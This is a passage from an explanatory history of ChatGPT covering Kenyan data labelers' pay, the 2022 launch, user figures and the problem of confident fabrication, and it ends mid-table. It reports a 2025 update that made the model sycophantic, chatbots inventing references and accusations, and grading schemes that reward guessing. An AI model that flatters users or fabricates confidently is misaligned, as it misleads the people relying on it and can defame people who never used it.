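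OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 for each hour of work. The junior labelers, who made up most of the teams, earned a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month and a bonus of about $70 for handling explicit material. After tax they took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour, depending on whether they met their targets. Senior staff who checked their work could earn up to $2 an hour. Perrigo gave the minimum wage of a Nairobi receptionist as $1.52 an hour. Sama disputed much of this account.

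| Disputed point | Workers and documents, as Perrigo reported them | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Hourly pay after tax | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counseling | Rare and unhelpful; two workers had only group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists, available at any time |
| Why the work ended early | Managers blamed press coverage of Sama's work for Facebook | OpenAI asked for illegal images |

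The workers' account of their pay is better documented than Sama's, since Perrigo saw payslips and Sama would not say which jobs earned the higher amounts. The two accounts are closer on monthly pay than on hourly pay. In a statement quoted by Condia, Sama said it paid between $210 and $323 a month, and a junior labeler's salary and bonus in Perrigo's account add up to about $240. Sama also said that the $12.50 covered premises, benefits, team leaders and quality checks. That is a normal way to price outsourced labor, but it doesn't show how much of the difference between the $12.50 and the workers' pay Sama kept.

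The number of passages each labeler read per shift is harder to settle. At the workers' upper figure of 250, a labeler has a little over two minutes for each passage, and at Sama's figure of 70, nearly eight. OpenAI valued the work at about $150,000, which pays for 12,000 hours at $12.50 an hour. In that time, labelers could complete about 93,000 readings at Sama's rate, or 200,000 to 330,000 at the workers'. Perrigo wrote that OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages, which fits Sama's rate better. But the workers' figure could also be right if several people read each passage.

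OpenAI told Perrigo that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said its "previous understanding" was that workers could get individual counseling, could decline any work without penalty and would have only limited exposure to explicit text. Markov and colleagues had given similar assurances in their paper, adding that counselors vetted labelers before they agreed to take part. OpenAI depended on its contractors to keep these promises, and the workers' testimony suggests that Sama did not fully keep them.

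The labeling instructions did not cover every case. In March 2022 one worker asked OpenAI's researchers whether an explicit story counted as sexual violence when a character's consent was ambiguous. The document in which she asked contains no reply.

### The image pilot and the end of the contracts

In February 2022 Sama also began collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, in a pilot that appears unrelated to ChatGPT. Sama delivered 1,400 images and billed OpenAI $787.50. According to the billing document, some of the images were in the category "C4", OpenAI's label for child sexual abuse material.

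Sama said that its agreement had not mentioned illegal content and that OpenAI sent additional instructions naming illegal categories only after work had begun. OpenAI called this a miscommunication and said it had never wanted C4 material. OpenAI's statements are hard to reconcile. It first confirmed receiving images that included C4, then said it had not opened the files and so could not confirm what they contained.

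Sama cancelled all its work for OpenAI within weeks and delivered the last labeled text in March 2022, eight months early. The image pilot may not have been the only reason. On 14 February, TIME published an investigation of Sama's content moderation for Facebook, and three days later Sama's chief executive told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Four employees said their managers gave them the article as the reason. Either the article or the image pilot, which also took place that February, could have been enough to end the work.

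The cancellation spared the labelers further exposure, but most of them lost the $70 bonus and some lost their jobs. One recalled telling managers that the work had been "a way to provide for our families."

### Labeling abuse and ranking answers

News reports often treat Sama's workers as the people who taught ChatGPT to talk. *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation* (Musau, 2023) credits them with building the chatbot. The headline of Nairobi News' *ChatGPT trainers want Parliament to probe exposure to harmful content* calls them "trainers", nearly the same term OpenAI used for the people who wrote and ranked its dialogues.

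The Sama labelers Perrigo described read passages and decided which kind of abuse, if any, each contained. OpenAI used their labels to train a detector for such text, whereas it used the trainers' rankings to train ChatGPT's reward model. The figure of less than $2 an hour covers only the three dozen or so workers on OpenAI's three contracts with Sama, not OpenAI's other labelers.

### Petitions, unions and lawsuits

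On 1 May 2023, moderators in Nairobi voted to form the African Content Moderators Union. *Facebook, Youtube and TikTok content moderators in Kenya form labour union* (Madung, 2023) reports that its founders included people who had worked on ChatGPT. One of them was Richard Mathenge, whom TIME later profiled.

In July, Mathenge and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate OpenAI and Sama. They also asked it to examine whether the labor ministry had protected young Kenyans working for foreign technology companies. One petitioner, Okinyi, said in a press report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre that he had read up to 700 passages a day. Over a nine-hour shift, that would leave about 46 seconds per passage, so the figure may describe his worst days or his shortest texts. He also said the work had damaged his mental health and that his wife had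 left him because he had changed. OpenAI acknowledged to ITWeb Africa that this had been "challenging work", while Sama disputed the claim that it had offered little psychological support.

The petition was not a lawsuit. The major court cases concern Facebook moderators, whom Sama also employed, but they bear on OpenAI's labelers because in both arrangements a foreign company bought the work and a local contractor employed the workers. Meta, Facebook's owner, argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that the company could face proceedings there (Radio Generation, *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*, 2026).

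In December 2024 Kenyan President William Ruto told Sama's representatives that the government had changed the law and that nobody could take them to court again. But according to Internazionale's *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (2026), the amendments that parliament made to the bill in August 2026 make contractors such as Sama liable for workers' claims even when another company benefits from the work, which in effect frees the foreign client from liability. If the amendments take effect in that form, they would also protect a company in OpenAI's position.

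The moderators' case was still before the court in October 2026. That April, the court had ordered only that a Meta director appear for cross-examination, though allAfrica's *Court Backs Facebook Moderators in Case Against Meta, Sama* presented the order as a victory. The moderators are seeking $1.6 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Former Meta contractor Sama to lay off more than 1,000 workers* (2026).

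There is little sign that pay has improved across the industry. In March 2026, *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) still described Kenyan labelers as underpaid. By then they had their own organization, the Data Labelers Association. The next month, Sama gave notice of 1,108 layoffs after Meta ended a major contract. In November, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that the company was closing and selling its assets. Under the August amendments, workers would have to bring claims against their contractor, which may have little left to pay them if it is in liquidation.

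## The launch and the scale of adoption

By autumn 2022 OpenAI had a working chat model but no settled plan to release it. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes, "None of us were that enamored by it." According to the Forbes report (quoted in Willison, 2025), chief executive Sam Altman and others shelved the chatbot that autumn to work on tools for particular fields, then returned to it in November after those tools failed to catch on among the staff.

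### A year for the model, ten days for the product

In The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024), team members recalled debating the chatbot's scope during the same period. Some wanted to narrow it to meetings, writing or coding, while Schulman argued for keeping it general. The team had given a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, and Nick Turley, who ran the product, emailed each of them daily. Fedus recalled that about 10% used it every day, which would be about five people. Two testers, both company founders, kept it going for 12 to 16 hours a day. The team later took these habits as a sign that people would keep using it, but five daily users out of about 50 gave little reason to expect mass adoption.

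Schulman made the final decision to launch about two weeks before the end of November, and the team canceled its Thanksgiving plans. In *Inside ChatGPT*, a 2025 podcast interview with Turley, Rachitsky says the launch came ten days after the decision. Both figures may describe the same period, since two weeks contain ten working days.

The popular claim that OpenAI built ChatGPT in ten days is true only of the last stage, a sprint in which OpenAI turned an existing model into a public website and tested it for safety. Schulman recalled that his team worked on the model itself for most of 2022. Christina Kim, a researcher on the team, told The Verge that much of the system already existed when the sprint began, and Schulman told Heaven that testers had been using earlier versions for a few months.

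The team kept the product small. It launched without a history of past conversations, although the staff expected people to want one, and users requested that feature first. In a podcast from OpenAI (2025), Turley said the product was going to be called "Chat with GPT-3.5" until a late-night decision roughly a day before launch.

That same night, as research chief Mark Chen recalled on the podcast, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever asked the model ten tough questions and found perhaps five of the answers acceptable. The staff then had to decide whether to launch. Five out of ten was weak evidence for or against launching. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 19% to 81%, and Sutskever's questions were harder than those most people would ask.

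### Why OpenAI did not wait

OpenAI could have waited to launch with GPT-4, and some staff wanted a more polished product first. Kim and Fedus told The Verge that Schulman cast the deciding vote for an early release, with Altman's support, because Schulman and Altman both thought it was important to give people access to AI quickly.

In its launch post, OpenAI said it was releasing ChatGPT to get feedback and learn about the model's strengths and weaknesses. It invited users to report bad answers and ran a contest for the best reports, with prizes of up to $500 in credits. The post dates from launch day, so OpenAI didn't make up this motive after ChatGPT succeeded. The desire for feedback explains why OpenAI wanted the public to try the model, but not why it chose that week.

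The holidays better explain why ChatGPT launched that week. Turley called them a "natural forcing function", and the podcast's host, Andrew Mayne, recalled that if a project slipped past a certain point in November, it would not come out until February.

There is less direct testimony about competition. The Verge cites a New York Times report that some team members feared other companies would release chatbots first. Forbes also cites the boom that followed Stable Diffusion, an image generator, as part of the reason OpenAI revived the project. Fear of a rival would explain why OpenAI didn't wait for GPT-4, but so could a wish for feedback on a weaker model before releasing a stronger one. Competition probably affected the timing, but the two colleagues who described the deciding vote gave a different reason for it.

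### Why expectations were low

OpenAI had demonstrated a chatbot at Microsoft's Build conference earlier in 2022, but hardly anyone noticed. Other companies' chatbots had drawn criticism. In August, Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public, and reporters soon published conversations in which it repeated conspiracy theories and criticized Meta's chief executive. In mid-November, while OpenAI was preparing its launch, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific work. It generated false research, and Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days.

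ChatGPT also made things up, but OpenAI had promised less than Meta. Meta had offered Galactica as a tool to help scientists, for whom an invented paper is worse than useless, while OpenAI called ChatGPT a research preview and warned that it could give false answers. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, later told Heaven that a single factual error became a big issue for Google and Microsoft because people expect a search engine to be right and expect less of "a playful chatbot".

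GPT-3.5 had been available for months, and familiarity with it lowered expectations further. Chen thought that people who build models get used to their abilities so quickly that they find it hard to imagine using a model for the first time.

Staff who guessed how many people would use ChatGPT mostly guessed far too low. Willison (2023) quotes a report of a betting pool on the number of users in the first week, in which the highest guess was 100,000. The Verge describes a poll on the company's Slack in which most guesses fell between 10,000 and 50,000, though one person suggested a million and colleagues called it wildly optimistic. The two accounts differ on the highest guess, perhaps because they describe separate polls or because the million was a remark and not a bet. ChatGPT had a million users within five days, 20 to 100 times what most of the Slack poll's participants predicted.

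### Safety testing before the launch

Two weeks before the launch, nobody had tested the system's security, according to Kim, and the team spent much of the sprint on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Leike told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model", that outside groups did the same, and that trusted users with early access sent comments. "Everybody" is probably an exaggeration, because according to the report that Willison quotes, many employees, including some in safety functions, did not realize ChatGPT had launched. OpenAI also ran its moderation classifier on the service to warn about or block some unsafe text, and expected the classifier to make mistakes.

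OpenAI judged ChatGPT's safety by comparing it with models that were already available. Agarwal said the team did not see ChatGPT as a completely new risk, since GPT-3.5 was already in use and OpenAI considered that model safe enough. In tests, ChatGPT gave unwanted answers only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also gave, and training on human preferences had taught ChatGPT to refuse many requests. Schulman worried most about fabrication. Before release, he required ChatGPT to be better than InstructGPT and other available models on factual accuracy and safety, and he said "limited evaluations" showed it was a bit better on both.

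This reasoning is sound about the model but leaves out the number of people using it. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 produces a seriously harmful answer. A service with 10,000 conversations a day would produce one such answer every ten days, and a service with 10 million would produce 100 a day. GPT-3.5 had reached the public mainly through developers' products, while anyone could open ChatGPT for free and share a screenshot of what it wrote. Agarwal herself told Heaven that ChatGPT's popularity had made problems the team already knew about "become critical". OpenAI had not expected that popularity, and its comparison with GPT-3.5 would have been easier to defend if ChatGPT had had an audience of 50,000.

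### The first days

OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 with a blog post and a few tweets. In the tweets, Altman called it "an early demo of what's possible". It had no waiting list, which Rachitsky counts among the accidental decisions that changed history.

Users in Japan overloaded the servers within hours, while the researchers in San Francisco slept. Turley first thought the usage dashboard had broken. On the second day he attributed the traffic to a local craze in Japan, and on the third he accepted that ChatGPT had gone viral but was sure interest would fade. By the fourth he thought it would change the world. Altman was still cautious some weeks later. Mayne remembers him telling staff at the company's Christmas party that the excitement would die down.

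### What the user figures count

OpenAI's own figures appear in *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a working paper by economists at the company, Duke and Harvard. The best-known outside figure is 100 million monthly users in January 2023. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Inquirer Business, 2023) reported that the bank UBS estimated it using data from Similarweb, a web-analytics firm. Two press reports give figures for 2026. The Information (2026) drew on figures that OpenAI had shared internally, and *ChatGPT a 4 ans* (Laurence, 2026) repeated a number that OpenAI announced at its developer conference.

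| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | Over 1 million | Registered users | Chatterji and colleagues |
| January 2023 | 100 million | Estimated monthly visitors | Inquirer Business |
| End of January 2023 | Over 30 million | "Users", with no definition | The Verge |
| November 2023 | Over 100 million | Accounts active in a week | Chatterji and colleagues |
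| November 2024 | Almost 350 million | Accounts active in a week | Chatterji and colleagues |
| July 2025 | Over 700 million | Weekly accounts, plus browsers used without logging in | Chatterji and colleagues |
| July 2026 | Nearly 1 billion | Weekly active users | The Information |
| September 2026 | Over 1.2 billion | Weekly active users | Laurence |

The figure of one million users is the most reliable early number because OpenAI could count its own accounts. It includes everyone who signed up, even people who used ChatGPT only once.

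UBS could not see ChatGPT user accounts, so it relied on estimates of traffic to the website. Wodecki (2023), who had seen the bank's research note, gave a figure of 123 million in *ChatGPT May Be Fastest Growing App of All Time, UBS Says*. The article calls this figure both "monthly unique visitors" and "monthly active users", which are different measures. Someone who visits on a laptop and a phone can count as two visitors, and someone who finds the site full and leaves can count as one without ever using the model. Both effects make the estimate higher than the number of people who used ChatGPT.

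Similarweb's figure of about 13 million unique visitors on an average day in January adds up to some 400 million visits over the month, counting each person once per day. That works out to an average of four days each for 100 million people, or 13 days each for 30 million. Thirteen days is a lot for a new service that only a tenth of its first testers had used daily, so the lower figure may be a count of something narrower than visitors, or Similarweb's numbers may be too high. The true number for January remains uncertain because The Verge gives no source for the 30 million and the chart in OpenAI's paper has a point only every six months. "100 million users in two months" is best read as an estimate of visitors.

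Based on its estimate, UBS called ChatGPT the fastest-growing consumer application in history. TikTok had taken nine months to reach 100 million monthly users, and Instagram two and a half years. Synthedia's *OpenAI Rides ChatGPT Momentum to 667M Website Visits, 4B Page Views* attributes those two figures to Sensor Tower, which tracks mobile apps. The comparison is therefore between visitors to a free website and users of apps that people had to install. UBS's claim could still hold with the lower figure, since at a steady 15 million new users a month, ChatGPT would have reached 100 million in just under seven months. Its lead over TikTok would then be about two months instead of seven.

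OpenAI's figure of 100 million for November 2023 counts weekly users, while the same figure for January counted monthly users. At 13 million visitors a day, ChatGPT could have had at most 91 million different visitors in a week in January, and far fewer if many of them came back. It had clearly grown by November, although not steadily. Gordon (2023), in *Has the ChatGPT bubble burst?*, reported in July that traffic had fallen for the first time. Chatterji and colleagues found that the earliest group of users sent somewhat fewer messages during 2023 and did not start sending more again until late 2024. Altman's prediction was partly right about those early users, but newcomers more than made up for the decline.

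In the first few months after launch, about 80% of active users whose first names suggested a gender had typically masculine names. By June 2025 the share had fallen to 48%.

Even OpenAI counts accounts and browsers, so its figures somewhat exceed the number of people. One person can have two accounts, and since April 2024 people have been able to use ChatGPT without logging in, so clearing a browser's cookies can create a new "user". The paper also leaves out business and education plans, which lowers its count. The latest figure, 1.2 billion weekly users in September, needs the most care. The Information reported in late July 2026 that ChatGPT was just short of a billion, a target OpenAI had hoped to reach by the end of 2025. ChatGPT would have had to add about 200 million users in two months, after taking a year to add the previous 300 million. Laurence doesn't say how OpenAI defined an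 active user, so a change in the definition could account for part of the jump.

### Outages and the $20 subscription

OpenAI had prepared for a small experiment, and Turley said that "nothing was really set up to run a product". The company ran out of database connections and GPUs, the chips that run the model, and some suppliers limited how many requests it could send them. Most websites can handle a surge by adding ordinary servers, but each active chatbot conversation takes up time on expensive chips that are hard to get quickly.

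When ChatGPT was at capacity, visitors saw a page that said so, with a short poem about the outage. Turley thought GPT-3 had written the poem. The staff called the page the "fail whale". They made do with it through the winter break, then decided that a service that was down so often was not viable.

On 1 February 2023, OpenAI announced a paid plan in *Introducing ChatGPT Plus*. For $20 a month, subscribers got priority access at peak times, faster answers and new features first. The free version stayed, and OpenAI said that subscriptions would help pay for it. The plan did not itself add capacity, but it brought in money for more chips. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was looking for ways to cover its high running costs and make a profit.

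OpenAI set the subscription price quickly. Turley, in an interview that Willison quotes, described "this kind of panic attack" over the need to launch subscriptions while the product kept going down. He posted a Van Westendorp survey, a standard pricing method, on the chat platform Discord. Its four questions ask at what price a product would be too expensive to consider, expensive but still worth considering, a bargain, and so cheap that people would doubt its quality. The analyst plots the answers as curves and uses the points where they cross to find an acceptable price range. People on an AI company's Discord server are probably keener than the average user, which would push the range up. The team had been debating a slightly higher price but settled on $20, which many other companies later copied.

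### From single releases to frequent updates

In its launch post, OpenAI had promised regular model updates. The first ones came within weeks and dealt with complaints such as overlong answers, and by March 2023 OpenAI had updated ChatGPT several times. Agarwal told Heaven that the team chose what to fix in the first weeks by collecting some of the worst answers users had found, assessing each one and discussing how to fix it. Some of these answers had spread on Twitter, and others came from people who contacted the company privately.

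Turley compared OpenAI's earlier releases to hardware. The company rarely launched a model, had to get each one right because it did not plan to change it, and then moved on to the next big project. With ChatGPT it began to work more like a software company, making frequent changes and withdrawing those that failed. It could do this because the model ran on OpenAI's own servers, so one update reached every user at once. Working this way also made mistakes less serious, and Chen said the company came to see missed feedback as a drawback of delaying a release.

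By 2025, OpenAI was using user ratings to train its models. Chen said on the company's podcast that when users give an answer a thumbs up, OpenAI trains the model to write answers that would earn more of them. In the first weeks, by Agarwal's account, people picked out failures by hand. Unlike a labeler with written criteria, a user usually sees only one answer and may reward it for being pleasant. Chen acknowledged that, with the wrong balance, training on these ratings can make a model sycophantic, meaning that it flatters users and agrees with them too readily. A 2025 update had this effect, and OpenAI withdrew it after a small fraction of its heaviest users noticed the change.

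## Confident fabrications in public use

OpenAI could shorten ChatGPT's answers with an update, but it could not fix the model's confident false statements that way. OpenAI gave three reasons in its launch post. Reinforcement learning had no source of truth. Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Supervised training also misled the model, because the ideal answer depends on the information the model has, while people write demonstrations based on what they themselves know.

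### No source of truth

ChatGPT's reward model could only predict which answer a trainer would prefer. In a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, Schulman said RLHF relies on human approval, or "what's convincing, what sounds right", and that labelers don't always have the information to verify a statement. Suppose a trainer compares two short biographies of a minor chemist, one that gives an exact date of birth and one that describes the date as uncertain. A trainer who doesn't look it up may well prefer the first. If the date is invented, the ranking still rewards it, and the reward model may learn to favor exact dates in other biographies.

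Long answers make the problem worse. Schulman said that completely wrong answers were extremely rare. Most faulty ones mixed right and wrong information, and in an extreme case there might be a single error in 100 lines of code. A ranking records which answer the rater preferred, but not which sentence was false or how much the error mattered. An otherwise excellent answer with one false date can rank above a dull, accurate one, and training then makes the false date more likely along with the rest of the answer.

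### The cost of caution

A developer can reduce errors by training a model to say "I don't know" more often, but the model will then also withhold some correct answers. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 50% chance on each of 40 others. If it answers them all, it will get about 74 right and 26 wrong. If it declines the 40 harder questions, it will avoid about 20 errors but lose about 20 correct answers. Declining would make sense for medical advice but not for a quiz.

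The trade is much worse if the model declines the wrong questions. If it became more hesitant in general and declined 40 of the 100 at random, it would lose about 30 correct answers to avoid about 10 errors. ChatGPT seems to have had this problem. According to the launch post, it could claim not to know an answer, then answer correctly when the question was slightly reworded. InstructGPT had a similar fault when it hedged about the cannonball and the pumpkin.

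### How imitation teaches guessing

The third and least obvious reason is that even a correct demonstration can teach a model to fabricate. Schulman gave the example of a demonstration that asks for the name of the spin-off movie about Han Solo and answers "Solo". If the base model learned this fact from its original training text, the demonstration teaches it to state facts it has learned, but otherwise it teaches the model to produce a title it hasn't learned. The writer of the demonstration can't tell which case applies, because nobody has a list of the facts the model has learned.

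An essay from the GPT-3 period, *Behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, describes the result more exactly. ("Behavior cloning" is another name for learning to imitate demonstrations.) The demonstrator knows some fact h that the model does not, and the best imitation available to the model is

P(answer) = Σ P(answer | h) × P(h)

where the sum runs over all the values that h might have. In effect, the model draws a value of h at random according to its own beliefs, then answers as confidently as a person who had actually looked it up.

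Suppose someone now asks the tuned model about another film whose title it has not learned. Based on what it knows about similar films, it assigns probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% to three plausible titles. An informed writer would have named the right title without expressing doubt, so the model names one of the three without expressing doubt, whether or not it is right. It chooses each title with the probability it assigned. If those probabilities are accurate, it will be right 0.4² + 0.35² + 0.25² of the time, or about 35%.

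Hiring better-informed writers makes this problem worse because they supply more answers that the model has no way of knowing. Schulman said that training on incorrect answers can cause the opposite error, teaching a model to withhold information it has.

### Schulman's remedy

Schulman thought that a combination of methods could reduce fabrication considerably. Supervised fine-tuning on examples would teach the model how to express uncertainty, challenge a false premise or admit a mistake, but not when to do so. Reinforcement learning would teach it when, by rewarding correct answers and penalizing confident errors. The model could also look things up and cite its sources, as WebGPT had done.

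The plan depends on the model having some internal measure of what it knows. Schulman told Patel that a base model is "very calibrated" because its training requires it to assign a probability to everything. When a calibrated model gives answers a 70% probability, for example, about 70% of them are correct. He also said that models "don't hallucinate that badly" because they have some understanding of their own limits. On this view, post-training only has to connect what the assistant says to information the model already has. Schulman saw early signs of this in the chat model, which was better at recognizing its limits than the instruction-following models.

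Results from GPT-4 support him on base models but suggest that reinforcement learning can damage the measure it is supposed to use. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints two OpenAI charts of GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. The charts cover only questions with four fixed options, but OpenAI's training method clearly did not preserve calibration even on those.

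*Behavior cloning is miscalibrated* had predicted part of this problem. Reinforcement learning can correct overconfidence, but only if the reward detects overconfident answers and scores them lower. The drift penalty also hinders this correction, because it penalizes a change that makes the model more honest about its uncertainty as much as any other change of the same size.

### Stack Overflow's ban

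Stack Overflow, a site where volunteers answer programming questions, banned ChatGPT within a week of its launch. According to the policy, which Willison (2022) quoted on 6 December, people were posting thousands of ChatGPT's answers, many without the expertise or willingness to check them. The answers were often wrong but looked like they might be good. Someone who knew the subject often had to read one closely to tell that it was bad, and this work had "effectively swamped" the volunteers who maintained the site's quality.

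The moderators wrote that ChatGPT's average rate of correct answers was too low, but their published reasons give no figure. Their argument depends at least as much on how long answers take to check. If posting an answer takes one minute and checking it takes ten, a user who spends an hour pasting in answers creates ten hours of work for other people. Even a fairly accurate chatbot could overwhelm a site this way. The time needed for checking also explains why moderators would sanction people they believed had used ChatGPT even if their posts were otherwise acceptable, a rule reported in Vice's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers*.

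The ban was supposed to be temporary, but it was still in force in July 2026. Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026) extended it to all generative AI, including tools that only reword an answer someone has written.

*Unraveling the Impact* compared Stack Overflow with a Reddit forum and found that Stack Overflow's answers received more upvotes after the ban. Users also posted fewer questions and answers, and fewer people contributed for the first time. The upvotes suggest that readers thought the answers had improved, but they do not measure correctness. In the study's experiment with 440 participants, contributors made more effort to display their knowledge when a site restricted AI-generated content. Some of the extra upvotes may therefore reflect changes in how people wrote, not only the removal of bad answers.

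### The mayor who reported the bribes

A wrong answer about a person can harm someone who has never used ChatGPT. After Brian Hood became mayor of Hepburn Shire, northwest of Melbourne, in November 2022, members of the public told him that ChatGPT's answers named him as a guilty party in a bribery scandal from the early 2000s. According to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023), the answers falsely stated that he had served time in prison.

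Hood had worked for the company at the center of the scandal, a banknote-printing subsidiary of Australia's central bank. But he was the one who reported the bribes to the authorities, and he was never charged with a crime. According to a report reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Australian Mayor Threatening Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Libel*, his lawyers wrote to OpenAI on 21 March 2023 and gave it 28 days to correct the errors.

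OpenAI has not explained the error, but it probably came from patterns in news coverage. Stories about the scandal would have put Hood's name close to words such as "bribery", "charged" and "prison", and such stories mention far more defendants than whistleblowers. A language model with only a vague record of the case would tend to give him the more common role. Unlike in the film example, the model had learned something true, that Hood was connected with the scandal, and filled in the rest. A reader who checked would have found that connection, which made the false part more believable.

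Hood never obtained a ruling. He told The Courier (*Hepburn Shire mayor Brian Hood drops lawsuit against tech giant*) that pursuing the case would have cost tens of thousands of dollars, more than he could afford. He apparently dropped it by early 2024, since the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) discussed this as recent news that February. Many people had hoped for a test of whether developers are liable for what their models write, but his case did not provide one in Australia.

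### Walters v. OpenAI

The American radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI on 5 June 2023. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025) describes the suit as apparently the first over a chatbot's defamatory output. A journalist named Riehl, writing about an unrelated lawsuit, had asked ChatGPT to summarize the complaint. According to Walters' *Plaintiff's Brief in Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, ChatGPT described a nonexistent case, "Gottlieb v. Walters", in which Alan Gottlieb was suing Walters for embezzling money from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group.

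The ABA Journal reports that when Riehl asked ChatGPT to open a link to the complaint, it at first replied, accurately, that it could not, and that it gave the false summary only after further queries. Riehl found within about an hour and a half that the claims were false, and he never published them.

The Georgia court refused to dismiss the suit and gave no reasons. After both sides had gathered evidence, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* counts three independent grounds for the ruling. Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as stating "actual facts". According to the lawyer Yaron Dori's summary of the order, ChatGPT had warned Riehl that it could not access the internet or the linked complaint, and that the complaint was filed after the period its training data covered.

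Cason also found no evidence of fault. OpenAI had presented evidence that it led the industry in trying to reduce such errors, and Walters had not shown what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, which in American law means the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true, and he offered no evidence of that.

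The ruling offers little guidance for cases with facts less favorable to OpenAI. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, finds the result hard to dispute because only one person saw the statement, that person knew ChatGPT's limits and concluded the statement was false, and there was no evidence of real harm to Walters' reputation. A private individual whose employer believed a similar accusation would have a much stronger claim. Hood's complaint was closer to that situation because several people had apparently seen the accusation, but he was a public official and would have sued under Australian law.

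The court treated ChatGPT's warnings as a reason for Riehl not to believe the summary. The exchange also shows that a model taught to describe its limits may not stay within them. Schulman's team had easily taught an early version to say that it could not send emails, but in this case ChatGPT correctly said that it could not open the complaint and then summarized it anyway.

### Why invented references look real

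ChatGPT's fabrications included references to articles and papers that did not exist, a fault it shared with Meta's Galactica. References are unusually easy to fake convincingly because their format is regular and a field's researchers, journals and title wording are fairly predictable. The exact combination in a real reference is not predictable, so a model that has not learned it has to guess.

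In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. He wrote *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001. ChatGPT, running the newer model GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and gave the year as 2002. Its answer had the right university and field, and only the title and year were wrong. DeepSeek's chatbot invented a different title and gave Harvard and 2005, while Meta's Llama invented a third and gave MIT and 2007.

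One question to three chatbots shows that the fault outlasted the models of 2022, but it can't establish how often the fault occurs. Kalai and Vempala (2023) had already argued in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that it has a statistical cause. They showed that a model that predicts text well should produce some false statements even if its training text contains none.

### How errors begin in the base model

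The 2025 paper extends this argument by comparing the task of writing true statements with the task of judging whether a given statement is true. Writing is at least as hard in a certain sense, because a model that reliably wrote only true statements could also be used to judge them. So a model that can't tell true statements from false ones will also write false ones.

To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training data and half are errors chosen at random. They turn the language model into a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. They then prove that

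error rate ≥ 2 × (share misjudged) − V/E − δ

The error rate is how often the model writes something false. V is the largest number of valid responses to any question and E is the smallest number of wrong ones. δ measures miscalibration at the threshold. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training data.

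For example, a question about someone's birthday has two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so V/E is about 0.5%. If the model misjudges 10% of the statements in the test and δ is close to zero, at least 19% of what it writes about birthdays will be false.

A base model's δ is usually small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the threshold, rescaling those probabilities would improve its next-token predictions, so training would tend to correct them. The formula does allow a model with a large δ to avoid falsehoods. For example, a model that always said "I don't know" would never state one, but it would be terrible at predicting ordinary text.

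For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on what share of them appear only once in the training data. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 200 out of 1,000 statements about birthdays concern people mentioned only once, then about 20% of further statements would probably concern people not mentioned at all. The model has no information about those people, but it has learned that sentences about birthdays usually contain a date, so it supplies one. By this estimate, a base model would get at least about 20% of such birthdays wrong, though it would seldom be wrong about Einstein's, which appears many times.

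Some false answers come from a weakness in the model rather than from missing information. For example, when Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason step by step, spelled the word out and counted correctly.

### How grading rewards a guess

The proof applies to base models, and Kalai and colleagues reject the popular claim that fabrication is inevitable. A program could answer questions from a database and a calculator, say "I don't know" to everything else, and never fabricate. They argue that fabrication survives post-training largely because of how developers grade their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Of ten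 popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give partial credit, but possibly less than for a fair answer that included fabrications.

They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

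p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. The table applies this formula to a model that is 60% sure of one answer and 80% sure of another. (For a threshold of 75%, the paper gives a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% | Expected score at 80% |
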